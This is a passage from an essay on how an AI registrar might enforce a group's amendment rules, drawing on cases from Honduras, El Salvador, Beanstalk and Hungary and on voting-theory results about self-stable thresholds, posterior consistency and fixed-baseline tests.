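*Honduras* (Landau, 2015) describes how these protections failed. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya defied court orders by preparing a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly that could write a new constitution. His opponents believed he wanted to escape the term limit, though he never admitted this. On 28 June soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress declared him removed, though the constitution gave it no power to remove him. In 2012 Congress, again without legal authority, replaced four of the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional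 chamber.

On 22 April 2015 that chamber set the term limit aside. Fifteen members of Congress, almost all from the National Party, and a former president, Rafael Callejas, had asked it to do so, according to *Report on Term-Limits Part I*. The judges first voted 5–0, but one reversed his vote later that day, as Fox News reported in *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban on presidential*. Juan Orlando Hernández, the sitting president, ran again in 2017 and won a second term.

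The court held that the limit violated human rights such as voters' free choice and freedom of speech. It argued that the country no longer needed the limit and cited a truth commission's finding that making it unamendable may have contributed to the 2009 crisis. Landau finds the reasoning weak. Courts in several countries have struck down amendments for conflicting with a constitution's basic principles, but this court struck down part of the original constitution. Germany's constitutional court accepted in passing in 1951 that a court could do this, but Landau and colleagues note that it never has. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, think the case may be one of "abusive constitutionalism by court", in which judges use the tools of democratic defence to undermine democracy.

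An AI registrar could not have stopped the soldiers in 2009, and in 2015 it would have had two bad options. No one had proposed an amendment, so it had nothing to refuse. It could have recorded the ruling, which would have ended the permanent rule, or kept enforcing the limit, which would have meant software overruling the country's highest court. Congress had unlawfully replaced most of the judges, which may seem to justify defiance, but the registrar would have had to judge whether the court was legitimate to know that. The first policy was appealing because it required no such judgement.

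### When the guard never bends

Written rules usually depend on people who could break them. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why constitutional arrangements survive opposition at all, since they last only if powerful people choose to uphold them. Under enough pressure, officials find an exception, reinterpret a word or ignore a violation. This flexibility helped to destroy a safeguard in Honduras, but in 1787 it let Americans replace a constitution they could not repair. Prakash and Sunstein (2025), in *Radical Constitutional Change*, describe how Americans have at times abandoned seemingly settled constitutional principles through changes in understanding and practice.

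An AI that controls the bank account or the voting software and never yields would stop people from breaking entrenched rules, whether to abuse power or to escape a bad rule. Gilbert's model assumes that people comply with entrenched rules. This kind of AI would come close to making that true, so a clause written to be permanent would be permanent in practice, perhaps for the first time.

Drafters may not have wanted their unamendable clauses strictly enforced. Albert observes that the Central African Republic and Chad made fundamental rights unamendable largely for public relations. Real enforcement of those rights would be welcome, but an AI guard would be just as strict about a bad clause included for show. It might also revive obstacles that custom has removed. Perry's example is Canada, where a bill needs the Governor General's assent to become law, but convention leaves no discretion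 to refuse it. A guard that relied only on the legal text would conclude that the Governor General could veto bills.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* discusses a broader form of this worry, which concerns AI agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare such agents to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automated checking could also apply rarely enforced rules in cases where legislators never intended them to apply. They conclude that an AI should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws.

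Amendment thresholds are only partly comparable to traffic laws. Drivers expect some tolerance around a speed limit, but nobody expects an official to count 74 votes as 75. Amendments are also rare and public, unlike the thousands of small infringements that perfect traffic enforcement would catch. A guard can therefore enforce a threshold strictly without upsetting anyone's reasonable expectations, as long as members can still change the threshold. Strict enforcement is much more worrying for a rule that nobody may ever change, because no one can then correct a mistake in the rule or in the guard's reading of it.

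O'Keefe and colleagues also argue for strictness on the grounds that lawsuits and prosecutions do little to restrain governments, so preventing unlawful acts beforehand matters more when the state is acting. That supports checking the vote count without exception when the people seeking the change already hold power. It does not help with Germany's dispute over Article 79(3), where the guard would have to choose between the article's wording and its purpose. The workshop report points out that this choice is a design decision, which the AI then applies automatically and on a large scale. If a thousand associations used the same registrar, one bad reading would affect them all.

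### Fixing less, or fixing it for a limited time

A designer who wants some of the protection without the permanence can start by keeping the fixed core small. For the association, it might contain four items: members decide on amendments by voting, every member gets notice and one vote, no amendment may abolish the power to amend, and the list itself is protected. None of these sets a numerical threshold that could become impossible to meet if participation falls. Special interests have a strong incentive, as Gilbert warns, to entrench provisions that serve them. Florida's constitution, for instance, limits the caging of pregnant pigs. Adding to the list should therefore be very difficult.

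This core would not stop a bloc from lowering the threshold, so the threshold needs some other protection. One option is a temporary ban on changing it. The US constitution's clause protecting the slave trade was as indefensible as the Corwin Amendment, but the constitution barred amendments to it only until 1808. Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day of that year.

Constitutions that temporarily shield new provisions usually do so for five to ten years. Albert finds this too short for new values to become established and suggests about a generation, though not much over twenty years. If the association lost 2 per cent of its voters a year, amendment would become impossible after 15 years, so a twenty-year ban would be too long. A ten-year ban would end with about 82 voters left, which would give members some chance of repairing the rule. When the ban expires, the 75-vote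 rule should stay in force until members change it, because a bloc could simply wait for a temporary rule to lapse.

Scheduled reviews deal with problems that nobody notices in time. Fourteen American states automatically ask voters every 10 to 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention. The association's registrar could ask members every five years whether to reconsider the threshold, and report how many have been voting and when fewer than 75 are projected to be left. The review should only raise the subject, because if it also allowed the threshold to be changed by an easier vote, a bloc would use it to do so.

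Instead of unamendable clauses, Albert proposes ranking provisions by importance and making the highest-ranked ones harder to change, but never impossible. His sample rule requires a supermajority to approve the same change twice, five years apart. The interval tests whether support lasts, and elections in between let candidates take a position on the change. A charter could give its amendment rule the highest rank, as long as the stricter procedure also applied to changes to itself.

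Raising the number of votes required would not by itself distinguish between the association's two histories. If changing the threshold took 80 votes, the proposal with 76 supporters would fail whether a bloc was behind it or active members were trying to rescue the charter. A second vote at 75 works better against the bloc, because the proposal fails if two of the 16 outsiders change their minds. But it also fails if two of the 76 would-be rescuers stop voting before the second ballot. If 2 per cent stopped voting each year, only about 69 of them would still be voting after Albert's five years. An association with falling turnout would need a gap of a few months between votes. That is long enough to explain the proposal to 16 people, but it gives a patient bloc little reason to give up.

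## Checking the procedure and accepting whatever passes

Under the second policy, no part of the charter has to be permanent. The registrar checks only whether members followed the amendment rule, so it would lower the threshold both in the history where the bloc takes over the association and in the one where active members rescue it.

### Eight checks and the evidence for each

The registrar should run its checks in a fixed order, because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, it can't check whether a meeting had a quorum until it has established who could vote.

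| Check | What the registrar asks | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Did someone with the right to propose this change propose it? | The signed proposal, and the list of members or officers on that date |
| Notice | Did every member receive the proposal early enough? | Delivery records, and a dated copy that the proposers could not alter |
| Text | Did members vote on the same text that the notice contained and that the registrar is about to adopt? | A word-for-word comparison of all three versions, including any code |
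| Eligible voters | Did everyone who voted have the right to vote? | The membership roll on a date set before the vote |
| Quorum | Did enough members take part? | The attendance list or the ballots received, and the roll |
| Count | Did enough members vote yes, out of the right total? | A recount of the original ballots |
| Delay | Has the whole waiting period passed? | The recorded times of the notice and the vote |
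| Second vote | Did the same text pass again, after any election that the charter requires in between? | The same evidence for the second vote, and the date of the election |

If the charter makes some provisions unamendable, the registrar also has to check at the start whether the procedure can change the provision that the amendment targets. This is a check on content, but the registrar can often settle it by reading the charter's list of unamendable provisions.

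The evidence should come from someone other than the people who want the change, since they could invent it. The registrar also has to settle the roll before voting starts, because with a secret ballot nobody can pick out an ineligible person's vote afterwards.

A registrar does not have to resolve every doubt about a vote. If 90 members vote yes and the threshold is 75, the result stands even if 15 of those votes turn out to be invalid. If 76 vote yes, two invalid votes are enough to defeat the proposal.

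### Steps that the written rule leaves out

A registrar could check every item on this list and still accept an amendment that a court would strike down. El Salvador's constitution long required two votes on an amendment, the first by the sitting Legislative Assembly and the second by the next one. In April 2015 an Assembly with seven days left in office voted unanimously to lengthen the terms of deputies and local councils from three years to five. When a citizen challenged this, the Assembly replied that Article 248 contained the only requirements for an amendment and set no deadline for the first vote.

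The country's constitutional court, the Sala de lo Constitucional de la Corte Suprema de Justicia, rejected that argument in *33-2015 Inconstitucionalidad* (2017). The judges listed seven phases of a valid amendment: a proposal, public debate, a first vote, a period for informing the public, a second debate, ratification and publication. The period for informing the public has to come before the election, so that voters know where candidates stand when they choose the Assembly that will ratify or reject the amendment. Because the election was already over in 2015, the judges struck the amendment down for a procedural defect and held that a unanimous vote did not cure it.

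The ruling sets no fixed length for this period. The length has to be reasonable, given how complex the amendment is and how well officials publicise it, with the two-month election campaign as a reference point. A registrar can't tell from a timestamp alone what is reasonable, so following the ruling would require the kind of judgement that the second policy is supposed to avoid. A designer can reduce the problem by writing a number of days into the charter and adding binding court rulings to the list of checks, but there will still be some room for dispute about what the procedure includes.

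### The argument for checking nothing else

Albert (2021) argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that the US Constitution gets its legitimacy from being neutral about outcomes. Officials applying it ask whether a choice followed the required procedures, not whether it was morally right. The same is true of amendments, so "no principle is inviolable, no right is absolute, and no rule is unamendable".

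An AI registrar has its own reasons to be neutral. People who disagree about what the charter should contain can still agree to use the same registrar if it treats a proposal to raise the threshold exactly like a proposal to lower it. They would have less reason to trust an AI that favored some amendments, because its preferences might come from its developer and could change with the next version.

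The policy is also predictable. Members can run the checks themselves before the vote, fix a defective notice in time and know what will happen if they win. If the registrar makes a mistake such as miscounting the ballots, anyone with the same records can show it, but it would be much harder to show that the registrar had wrongly judged an amendment to be harmful.

Finally, members remain responsible for their own charter. Those who oppose a lower threshold have to persuade other members to vote against it, and can't rely on the registrar to block it. This matters most in the history where 22 members have stopped voting, because the others may not get a second chance to repair the rule.

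Albert sees neutrality as both the source of the Constitution's popular legitimacy and the greatest threat to its liberal democratic principles. Predictability has a similar drawback in the association, since the bloc also knows exactly what it has to do. How much this matters depends partly on which voting rules people would choose if they could change them whenever they had the votes.

### Barbera and Jackson's self-stable rules

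Barbera and Jackson study this mathematically in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; final version 2004). They call a voting rule self-stable if voters using it would not vote to replace it. More exactly, a threshold of s votes is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least s voters prefer to it.

In their model, voter i has a probability p of wanting change whenever a proposal comes up, and voters make up their minds independently. A voter cares only about how often the outcome is the one they want. Under a threshold of s, the chance of that is

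p × Pr(at least s − 1 others want change) + (1 − p) × Pr(at most s − 1 others want change).

If p is the same for everyone, all voters prefer simple majority, whether they are keen on change or wary of it. Each is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one, so each wants the larger side to win. Suppose the association's 100 members each have a 50 per cent chance of favouring any given amendment. With a threshold of 75, almost nothing passes, and each member gets the outcome they want about 50 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 51, that rises to about 54 per cent. All 100 would vote to lower the threshold, though there is no bloc and nobody is trying to take control, so a guard that treated every large cut in the threshold as an attack would be wrong here.

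When voters differ, a majority that makes the rule easier to change can let a minority raise the threshold to a level the majority dislikes and can't reverse. In one of the paper's examples, four of ten voters want change 1 per cent of the time and the other six want it 99 per cent of the time. The cautious four would like a threshold of 8, and the other six would like 4. If the threshold starts at 6, the six can lower it to 4. But then the cautious four have enough votes to raise it to 8, and the six can't lower it again.

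Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose three of five voters want change half the time, the fourth wants it three-eighths of the time and the fifth three-sixteenths. If a change needs 3 votes, the first three voters lower the threshold to 2. If it needs 2, the other two voters have enough votes to raise the threshold to 3. Thresholds of 1, 4 and 5 don't last either. This is why Barbera and Jackson describe using one rule for both ordinary business and amendments as "dangerously simplistic".

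They find that a separate rule for changing the voting rule can help. Simple majority for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it takes unanimity, and the voters' median preferred threshold is self-stable if changing it takes at least a majority. But the familiar combination of majority rule and a two-thirds requirement for changing it can fail. In a group of 16 where 11 members nearly always want change, those 11 would vote to lower the ordinary threshold below a majority, and they have just over the two-thirds needed to do so.

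A separate rule for changing a procedure offers little protection if it is too easy to meet. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve local school bonds, but a statewide proposition could change that threshold with a simple majority. In 2000 Proposition 39 cut the requirement to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent, less than either the old threshold or the new one.

The model does not cover all of the association's problem, because it gives voters no way to change the second rule in a two-rule constitution, which governs changes to the first. The association's 75-vote rule governs changes to itself, so it is closer to the single-rule case that Barbera and Jackson warn about.

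### Gafni's result on dictatorship

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that give everyone an equal vote. Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) drops that restriction, partly because members of many DAOs hold very different amounts of voting power. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no proposal to replace it would pass under that rule. The voters in his model also care only about how often they get their way.

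One of his theorems concerns simple games, which are voting rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous vote, for or against, always prevails. It shows that if each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, the only self-maintaining simple game is a dictatorship, in which one person decides everything.

This depends heavily on what voters do when a change makes no difference to them. Gafni uses worst-case tie-breaking, under which indifferent voters may vote for the change. Suppose any 75 members can amend the association's charter, and someone proposes letting two particular groups of 74 amend it too: members 1 to 74, and members 1 to 73 together with member 75. Members 1 to 73 belong to both groups, so they gain slightly. Members 74 and 75 belong to one group each, and for them the gains and losses cancel out. The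 change passes with 75 votes if those two vote yes anyway, but fails with 73 if they prefer to keep the current rule when they have nothing to gain.

Gafni's proof makes a similar change to any simple game that is not already a dictatorship. A dictator would never agree to such a change, because any other rule would sometimes produce an outcome the dictator opposed. The theorem shows that every other simple game can lose a vote to some alternative, which may be only slightly different. It does not show that ordinary voters will end up with a dictator.

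The result doesn't hold for weighted majority rules, the smaller class in which voters have fixed weights and a proposal passes if its supporters' combined weight exceeds a threshold of at least half the total. In Gafni's example, one voter has a veto but needs the support of any one other voter to pass a proposal. With five voters, the one with the veto gets their way about 97 per cent of the time and the others about 53 per cent. The others refuse a full dictatorship because it would reduce them to 50 per cent, so the rule maintains itself even though it is unequal.

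The result is much more favourable under what Gafni calls the optimistic approach, which counts a rule as self-maintaining if some belief shared by all voters would lead them to keep it. Every weighted majority rule passes this test, including the association's. As a rough illustration, suppose members expect only one amendment to matter, and 70 of them favour it. Those 70 would like a lower threshold but don't have the 75 votes needed to adopt one. If voters must instead keep a rule under every shared belief, and indifferent voters keep the current rule, the only rules that pass are those in which one or two people can pass a proposal by themselves.

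Voters who look further ahead might also reject a change that helps them now because it would lead to another that hurts them, as the six reformers in Barbera and Jackson's example should have done. Gafni tested this by computer on every weighted majority rule for three, four and five voters (11, 80 and 1,683 rules, respectively). With four and five voters, foresight made additional rules stable, including some that shared influence better. He has no general result for larger groups, so it is unclear how much foresight would help an association of 100.

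In Gafni's model too, more arrangements are stable when a separate rule governs changes to the voting rule. If changing the voting rule requires unanimity, ordinary majority rule among an odd number of voters remains stable whatever belief the voters share, provided that indifferent voters keep the current rule.

The 75-vote rule would not always survive, even with that protection. Suppose the association consists of three groups of 33, 33 and 34 members, and members expect each future amendment to have the support of exactly two groups, with every pair equally likely. No two groups have 75 votes, so every amendment fails and each member gets the result they want a third of the time. With a threshold of 66, every amendment passes and each member gets the result they want two-thirds of the time. All 100 would therefore vote for the lower threshold.

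Gafni also doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection in practice. People who control ordinary decisions also control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and may be able to use them to deprive the amendment rule of any effect, even if it formally remains in force.

### What these models leave out

Both papers assume that voters care only about winning votes. Real members may keep a high threshold because they think it fair, or because they promised to. Both also assume that voters understand the alternatives, but the 16 outsiders in the association vote for a threshold of 60 without seeing that it gives the bloc control.

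The assumption that voters decide independently is an even bigger limitation. Barbera and Jackson rely on it throughout, as does Gafni's dictatorship theorem. But members of a bloc vote together, and a guard worries about lowering the threshold mainly because a bloc might use the lower one.

Barbera and Jackson note that they also fix the set of voters and take the proposals as given, so nobody in their model can pack the membership or decide what comes to a vote. Gafni adds that people often abstain, which could affect his results. Neither paper estimates how long an unstable rule would last, and one may survive for decades if nobody organises a vote against it.

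The models undermine one argument for the second policy, which is that a rule must be good if people have kept it. In Gafni's dictatorship theorem, the only simple game that survives is dictatorship, the least democratic one. It also doesn't follow that a guard should resist change, because in some examples a lower threshold would make everyone better off.

### El Salvador's change to Article 248

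El Salvador's ruling party, Nuevas Ideas, used the old two-vote procedure to create a faster one. The outgoing Assembly approved the change to Article 248 on 29 April 2024, nearly three months after the general election and just before its term ended. The change needed only a simple majority of 43 votes at that stage, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas reforms Constitution despite timeline prohibitions* (2024).

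The party held 54 of the 60 seats in the new Assembly, according to International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024). The Assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025 by 57 votes to three.

Under the old Article 248, half of the deputies plus one could approve an amendment, but two-thirds of the next Assembly had to ratify it. The new text keeps that route and also lets an Assembly ratify its own amendment by a three-quarters vote. In an Assembly of 60, ratification takes 45 votes by the new route and 40 by the old. The ruling party could therefore claim that the change "adds greater rigidity", as *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution* (Gressier, 2025) reports.

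But the ruling party and its allies had 57 votes, so five more made no difference to them. Removing the election between the two votes mattered far more, because under the old route anyone who disliked an amendment could try to elect an Assembly that would reject it.

The Assembly soon used the new route to abolish public funding for political parties in February 2025. The change took about two weeks, whereas under the old procedure it would have had to wait for an election.

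Then, on 31 July 2025, the Assembly approved and ratified an end to presidential term limits in a single evening, by 57 votes to three. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) lists the main changes. A president can now run for re-election any number of times, terms last six years instead of five, and the candidate with the most votes wins without a second round. The Assembly also shortened President Nayib Bukele's current term by two years, to 2027, so that presidential, legislative and local elections would take place together.

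Under the old rule, ratification would have had to wait for the Assembly elected in 2027. Instead, Bukele registered in November 2026 to run for a third consecutive term in the election due in February 2027, according to Cooperativa's *Tras la reforma a su medida, Bukele ya es candidato* (2026).

A registrar that checked only the vote counts would have accepted every step. A more careful one would have had at least three objections.

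First, the April 2024 vote came after the election, and the constitutional court had struck down the 2015 amendment for the same defect. Voters had already chosen the Assembly that would ratify the change, and Gressier reports that neither Bukele nor the party had told them about it during the campaign.

The second objection concerns notice. An amendment must be published in the official gazette before it is ratified. On the evening of 31 July, the party's leader in the Assembly held up certificates as proof of publication. The newest edition on the gazette's website was a week old, and the new one had not appeared by midday the next day, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025). A certificate may technically satisfy the rule, but it gives the public no chance to read the text, so a registrar should look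 for the published edition itself.

The third objection is the strongest. When the Assembly created the faster procedure, it left in place Article 248's ban on amending the provisions on presidential alternation, which require the presidency to change hands. Olmedo argues that the July amendments broke this ban. The defence of those amendments is weaker still because the judges who had earlier allowed Bukele a second consecutive term were installed by the Assembly in 2021.

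Some Salvadoran lawyers went further and argued that Article 248 cannot be used to change itself. El Salvador Now's *Article on Constitution reform is unamendable clause according to specialists* (2024) quotes two of them. If they are right, a registrar should reject every meta-amendment unless the charter expressly allows it, and the second policy becomes much like the first. The argument doesn't apply to the association, because its charter applies the 75-vote rule to the number 75.

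El Salvador is therefore not a clear case of valid steps leading to one-party control. But a party with 57 of 60 votes could have avoided most of the defects by announcing the change to Article 248 before the election and waiting for the gazette to appear. Only the ban on changing presidential alternation would have remained, and the party might have tried to repeal that first. A registrar following the second policy could have slowed the party and made its plans more visible, but it probably could not have stopped the party if it followed every step.

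The policy also wouldn't let the registrar weigh how popular the change was, or whether people felt free to criticise the government. Bukele had won nearly 85 per cent of the valid votes in 2024, and ABC News' *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term* (2026) quotes him telling critics that most developed countries allow indefinite re-election of their head of government. Olmedo cites polling in which 67.3 per cent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him, but 57.9 per cent thought that people who criticised him or the government were likely to face negative consequences, which makes the first figure hard to interpret.

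### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project governed by its token holders, shows what can happen when software carries out a vote without human review. In 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds. After the required waiting period, the attacker took out a huge flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, and used it to gain enough voting power to pass the proposal. The attacker then took the funds and repaid the loan. The software counted the votes correctly and followed its rules throughout.

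The delay gave people time to read the proposal, but they could not know who would have the votes when it ended. The equivalent in the association would be a stranger acquiring 75 memberships on the morning of a meeting and giving them up by lunchtime.

A registrar can prevent this without judging what a proposal does by counting only votes that people already held on a date before the proposal became public. This makes a loan lasting a few seconds useless. The charter has to set that date, because a registrar that chose one after a suspicious vote would be changing the amendment rule itself. But the date would not stop a bloc whose 60 members joined honestly years ago.

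## How much support a change of threshold should need

A registrar can hinder such a bloc without judging an amendment's purpose. When a proposal would change the number of votes that amendments need, the registrar can require extra votes to pass it and work out how many by arithmetic. The charter has to contain this requirement, since the registrar may not add it on its own.

### Posterior consistency

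*In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) examines what voting rule a group could agree on before it has any rule. It starts from conditions that most people would accept: the group must either accept or reject each proposal, extra approvals must never turn an acceptance into a rejection, and it must not matter which members approve. Only rules that compare the number of approvals with a threshold meet these conditions. The group must also never accept two proposals that no member could approve together. The threshold must therefore be above half, since otherwise two separate halves could each pass their own proposal. The group starts with a simple majority, the lowest threshold left, and can vote to raise it.

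For votes on the threshold itself they add posterior consistency, which they call an "anti-hypocrisy" axiom. A change of threshold must pass under the new threshold as well as the current one. Moving from a threshold of d votes to one of d′ votes therefore needs

max(d, d′) votes,

which is the larger of the two. Raising the threshold from 51 to 75 takes 75 votes, and so does lowering it from 75 to 51.

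Suppose the association's threshold were 51, and a bloc of 55 had just given its own people every seat on the board. If the registrar checked only the current threshold, the bloc could use the same 55 votes to raise it to 75. If ten of the bloc's members later changed sides, the 55 members who wanted to reverse the takeover would be 20 votes short. Posterior consistency would block the increase, because 55 votes are fewer than 75. The bloc could raise the threshold to 55 at most, and the 55 members who later opposed the takeover could then reverse it.

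The test also weakens the takeover in which a bloc of 60 gets the threshold cut from 75 to 60 and then raises it to 95. The increase would need 95 votes, so the threshold would stay at 60. The 40 outsiders could then reverse the takeover with the help of 20 of the bloc's members, instead of the 55 they would need if the threshold were 95.

Some honest majorities will find the test too strict. If 60 members of an association want to raise its threshold from 51 votes to 75, perhaps to protect minorities, the test lets them raise it only to 60. They might argue that the low threshold is dangerous and that they want to use it only once more, to replace it. But by their own standard 60 votes are too few to change the charter, so they have little reason to complain when the registrar refuses the change on those grounds.

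A bloc can still lock in a win under posterior consistency. The bloc of 55 could instead propose that every amendment also needs the approval of the board, which it controls. The proposal would pass under the old rule, which requires 51 votes, and under the new one, because the board would approve it. The bloc would then have a veto over amendments without raising the threshold.

### The stable threshold h

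The test determines how many votes a change needs, but not where the threshold is likely to end up. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon study this in *How to Amend a Constitution?* (2021) by giving each voter a preferred threshold. Between two other thresholds on the same side of it, the voter prefers the nearer one. In the models of Barbera and Jackson and of Gafni, voters instead care only about how often they get their way.

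They define h as the largest threshold x for which at least a share x of voters want a threshold of x or higher. The letter comes from the h-index, which ranks scientists in a similar way. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

Take ten voters, of whom three prefer a threshold of 0.5, one prefers 0.6, three prefer 0.7 and three prefer 0.8.

| Threshold x | Voters who want x or higher | Voters the definition asks for | Enough? |
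|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7 | No |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 | No |

The largest threshold with enough voters is h = 0.6. The median preference is 0.7, because the fifth and sixth voters in order both want 0.7.

Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 are both stable. In this model, a threshold of 0.6 means more than 60 per cent, so a change takes seven of the ten votes. Six voters want a higher threshold and three want a lower one, so neither side can change it. At 0.7, a change takes eight votes, but only three voters want a higher threshold and four want a lower one.

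Abramowitz and colleagues also check whether a proposal would pass under the threshold it proposes. This matters if a group is tempted to break the current rule and use the new one to justify it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and someone proposes 0.6. The proposal would need seven votes under its own rule, but it has four. If the threshold is 0.6 and someone proposes 0.5, the proposal would need six votes and has three. Proposals to raise the threshold do even worse, because they would need more votes under their own rule than under the current one.

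The same reasoning explains their general result that every threshold from h to the median is stable under both checks. At most half the voters want a threshold below the median, and half is never enough to change the threshold in this model. By the definition of h, too few voters want a higher one.

A threshold of 0.5 would not last, because seven voters would raise it to 0.6, and seven votes are enough under both the 0.5 rule and the 0.6 rule. Six voters would rather raise it directly to 0.7. They have enough votes under the 0.5 rule, but posterior consistency requires the change to have enough votes under the new rule too, and a threshold of 0.7 takes eight.

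A plain majority vote between 0.6 and 0.7 would choose 0.7, by six votes to four. The 2021 paper instead recommends h, which is 0.6 here, because nobody can fairly complain about how the group reached it. The group starts at a simple majority and considers each higher threshold in turn. Seven voters approve the move to 0.6. The three who wanted 0.5 lose, but they believe a majority should be enough, and seven of ten is a majority. The six who want to go on to 0.7 also lose, but they believe a change should need at least eight votes. Voters also cannot gain by misstating their preferred threshold.

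Stability alone is a weak reason to choose a threshold. In the same group, a threshold of 0.8 would also be stable, because changing it would take nine votes and only seven of the ten would prefer 0.7. h also offers no protection from a large bloc. If 60 of the association's members want a bare majority and the other 40 want three-quarters, both h and the median are a bare majority. A registrar could usefully publish h at a scheduled review of the threshold, so that members know what they collectively prefer, but it should not move the threshold to h without a vote.

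### Lowering the threshold in steps

Posterior consistency adds no requirement when a proposal would lower the threshold, because the current threshold is already higher than the proposed one. Each successful cut also reduces the number of votes needed for the next.

Suppose the association's threshold is 75 votes and a bloc of 55 members wants to lower it to 51, which would let the bloc pass anything by itself. A direct cut would need the votes of 20 outsiders, and the bloc can't find 20 who would agree to a bare majority, so it proceeds in three steps.

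| Cut | Votes needed | Votes won | Outsiders who join the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 67 | 75 | 76 | 21 |
| 67 to 60 | 67 | 68 | 13 |
| 60 to 51 | 60 | 61 | 6 |

All three cuts to the threshold satisfy posterior consistency. But the charter originally required 75 votes for any change, and only 61 members ever voted for a threshold of 51.

The bloc may not need to deceive anyone. Suppose that 61 members (the bloc and six others) sincerely want a threshold of 51, seven want 60, eight want 67 and 24 want to keep 75. If members vote for every cut that doesn't take the threshold below the one they prefer, and against the rest, the three votes come out as in the table. The eight who wanted 67 help pass the first cut and end up with 51, which is further from their preference than 75 was. They would have done better to vote no, but to know that they would have had to foresee the second and third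 cuts.

The 2020 paper proves that once a group has used its procedure to choose a new threshold, repeating the procedure changes nothing. The proof covers only groups that start from a simple majority, where the threshold can only go up, so it does not apply to an association that starts at 75.

### Measuring each cut against an earlier threshold

A designer can close this gap by having the registrar remember the earlier threshold. Under a fixed-baseline test, the registrar measures every cut within a set period against the threshold in force when the period began. A change of threshold then needs

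max(current threshold, proposed threshold, threshold at the start of the period) votes.

If the period is five years and the bloc makes its first cut in March, the threshold at the start of the period is still 75 when the bloc proposes the second cut in June. The second cut therefore needs 75 votes, and it fails with 68. Ordinary amendments need only 67 votes after the first cut, so the members who wanted easier amendments still get them.

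The period should run backwards from the date of each vote. If it followed the calendar, with a new baseline every ten years, the bloc could make one cut on the last day of a period, a second the next day, and the third ten years later, so all three would take only ten years and a day. If the ten years were counted back from each vote, the three cuts would take at least twenty years.

The bloc could also try to get round the test by leaving the threshold alone and lowering the quorum, or by counting only the votes cast. To catch this, the registrar can keep a copy of the whole amendment rule from the start of the period and check whether the members who voted for the change could have passed an amendment under that rule. The test needs the same protection, so the registrar should treat a proposal to shorten the period or delete the baseline as a cut to the threshold.

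The fixed baseline stops only a bloc that could not have won enough votes for the whole change at the start. If 76 members vote to lower the threshold from 75 to 60 in a single step, the proposal passes both tests, whether 16 of them are being misled or all of them are trying to rescue the charter. A proposal backed by El Salvador's ruling party, with 57 of 60 votes, would also have passed both tests.

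### How long the period should be

A longer period slows a patient bloc but also blocks a larger number of honest reforms. In the association where 2 per cent of the remaining voters stop voting each year, about 82 still vote in year ten, when they cut the threshold from 75 votes to 67. Participation keeps falling, so they will eventually need another cut, which takes 75 votes until the period has passed.

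| Length of the period | Shortest time for the bloc's three cuts | Voters left when a second cut takes only 67 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 78 |
| 5 years | 10 years | 74 |
| 10 years | 20 years | 67 |

With a ten-year period, every remaining voter would have to agree to the second cut. A five-year period allows seven voters to disagree and still requires the bloc to stay united for a decade, so it seems better for an association like this. A state with steady turnout can use a longer period, and it needs one that spans at least one election, since otherwise the same legislature could make two cuts.

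The test would also stop members from lowering a threshold by trial and error. They might try 70 for two years, find that nothing goes wrong and want 65. If 72 agree, they have more than the current rule requires but three fewer than the baseline, so they have to wait.

Reformers can avoid most of these problems by proposing their final threshold at the start. The 82 voters in year ten could cut the threshold straight to 60 with the same 75 votes that a cut to 67 requires, and everyone would see the final number before voting. But if Gilbert is right that high thresholds let small changes through more easily than large ones, some reformers who could have won a cut to 67 will fail to win one to 60.

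### Delayed effect and intervening elections

A charter can instead let a cut pass under the current threshold but delay its effect, say for six months, during which the old threshold still applies to everything. This doesn't require reformers to find any more votes. But the delay alone gives opponents only time, because they would need 75 votes to repeal the change before it took effect.

The delay becomes much more useful if 26 members can cancel the change while it is pending. Any 26 members can already block an amendment under the 75-vote rule, so this only lets them use that existing power after they have had time to think.

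This right of cancellation distinguishes between the association's two histories more reliably than a second vote does. In the takeover, 24 members voted against the cut, so only two of the 16 misled outsiders would have to change their minds to bring the objectors to the 26 needed. In the rescue, two of the 78 active members voted no and 22 members are inactive. Even if all 24 objected, they would be two short. If two of the 76 rescuers stopped voting, the rescue would fail in a second ballot, but their absence would not count as an objection under the right of cancellation.

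The right to cancel a cut does not stop the threshold from being lowered in steps, because cancelling takes more objectors as the threshold falls. It would take 34 objectors to cancel the second cut and 41 to cancel the third. An association worried about both dangers would need the baseline as well as the delay.

For a legislature, the natural way to delay a change of threshold is to require two votes with an election between them. A party that wins an unusually large majority once then can't lower the threshold until voters have voted again. This works only if the party might lose that majority. Hungary's election of April 2026 was the fifth in a row to give a single party two-thirds of parliament, as the legal scholar Beáta Bakó points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026). Fidesz won that majority in the first four, so this rule would have made it wait at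 most four years to lower the threshold.

### Ohio and the state measures of 2026

Most recent American votes on thresholds have been about raising them. The two tests usually require the same number of votes for an increase, because the proposed threshold is the highest one involved.

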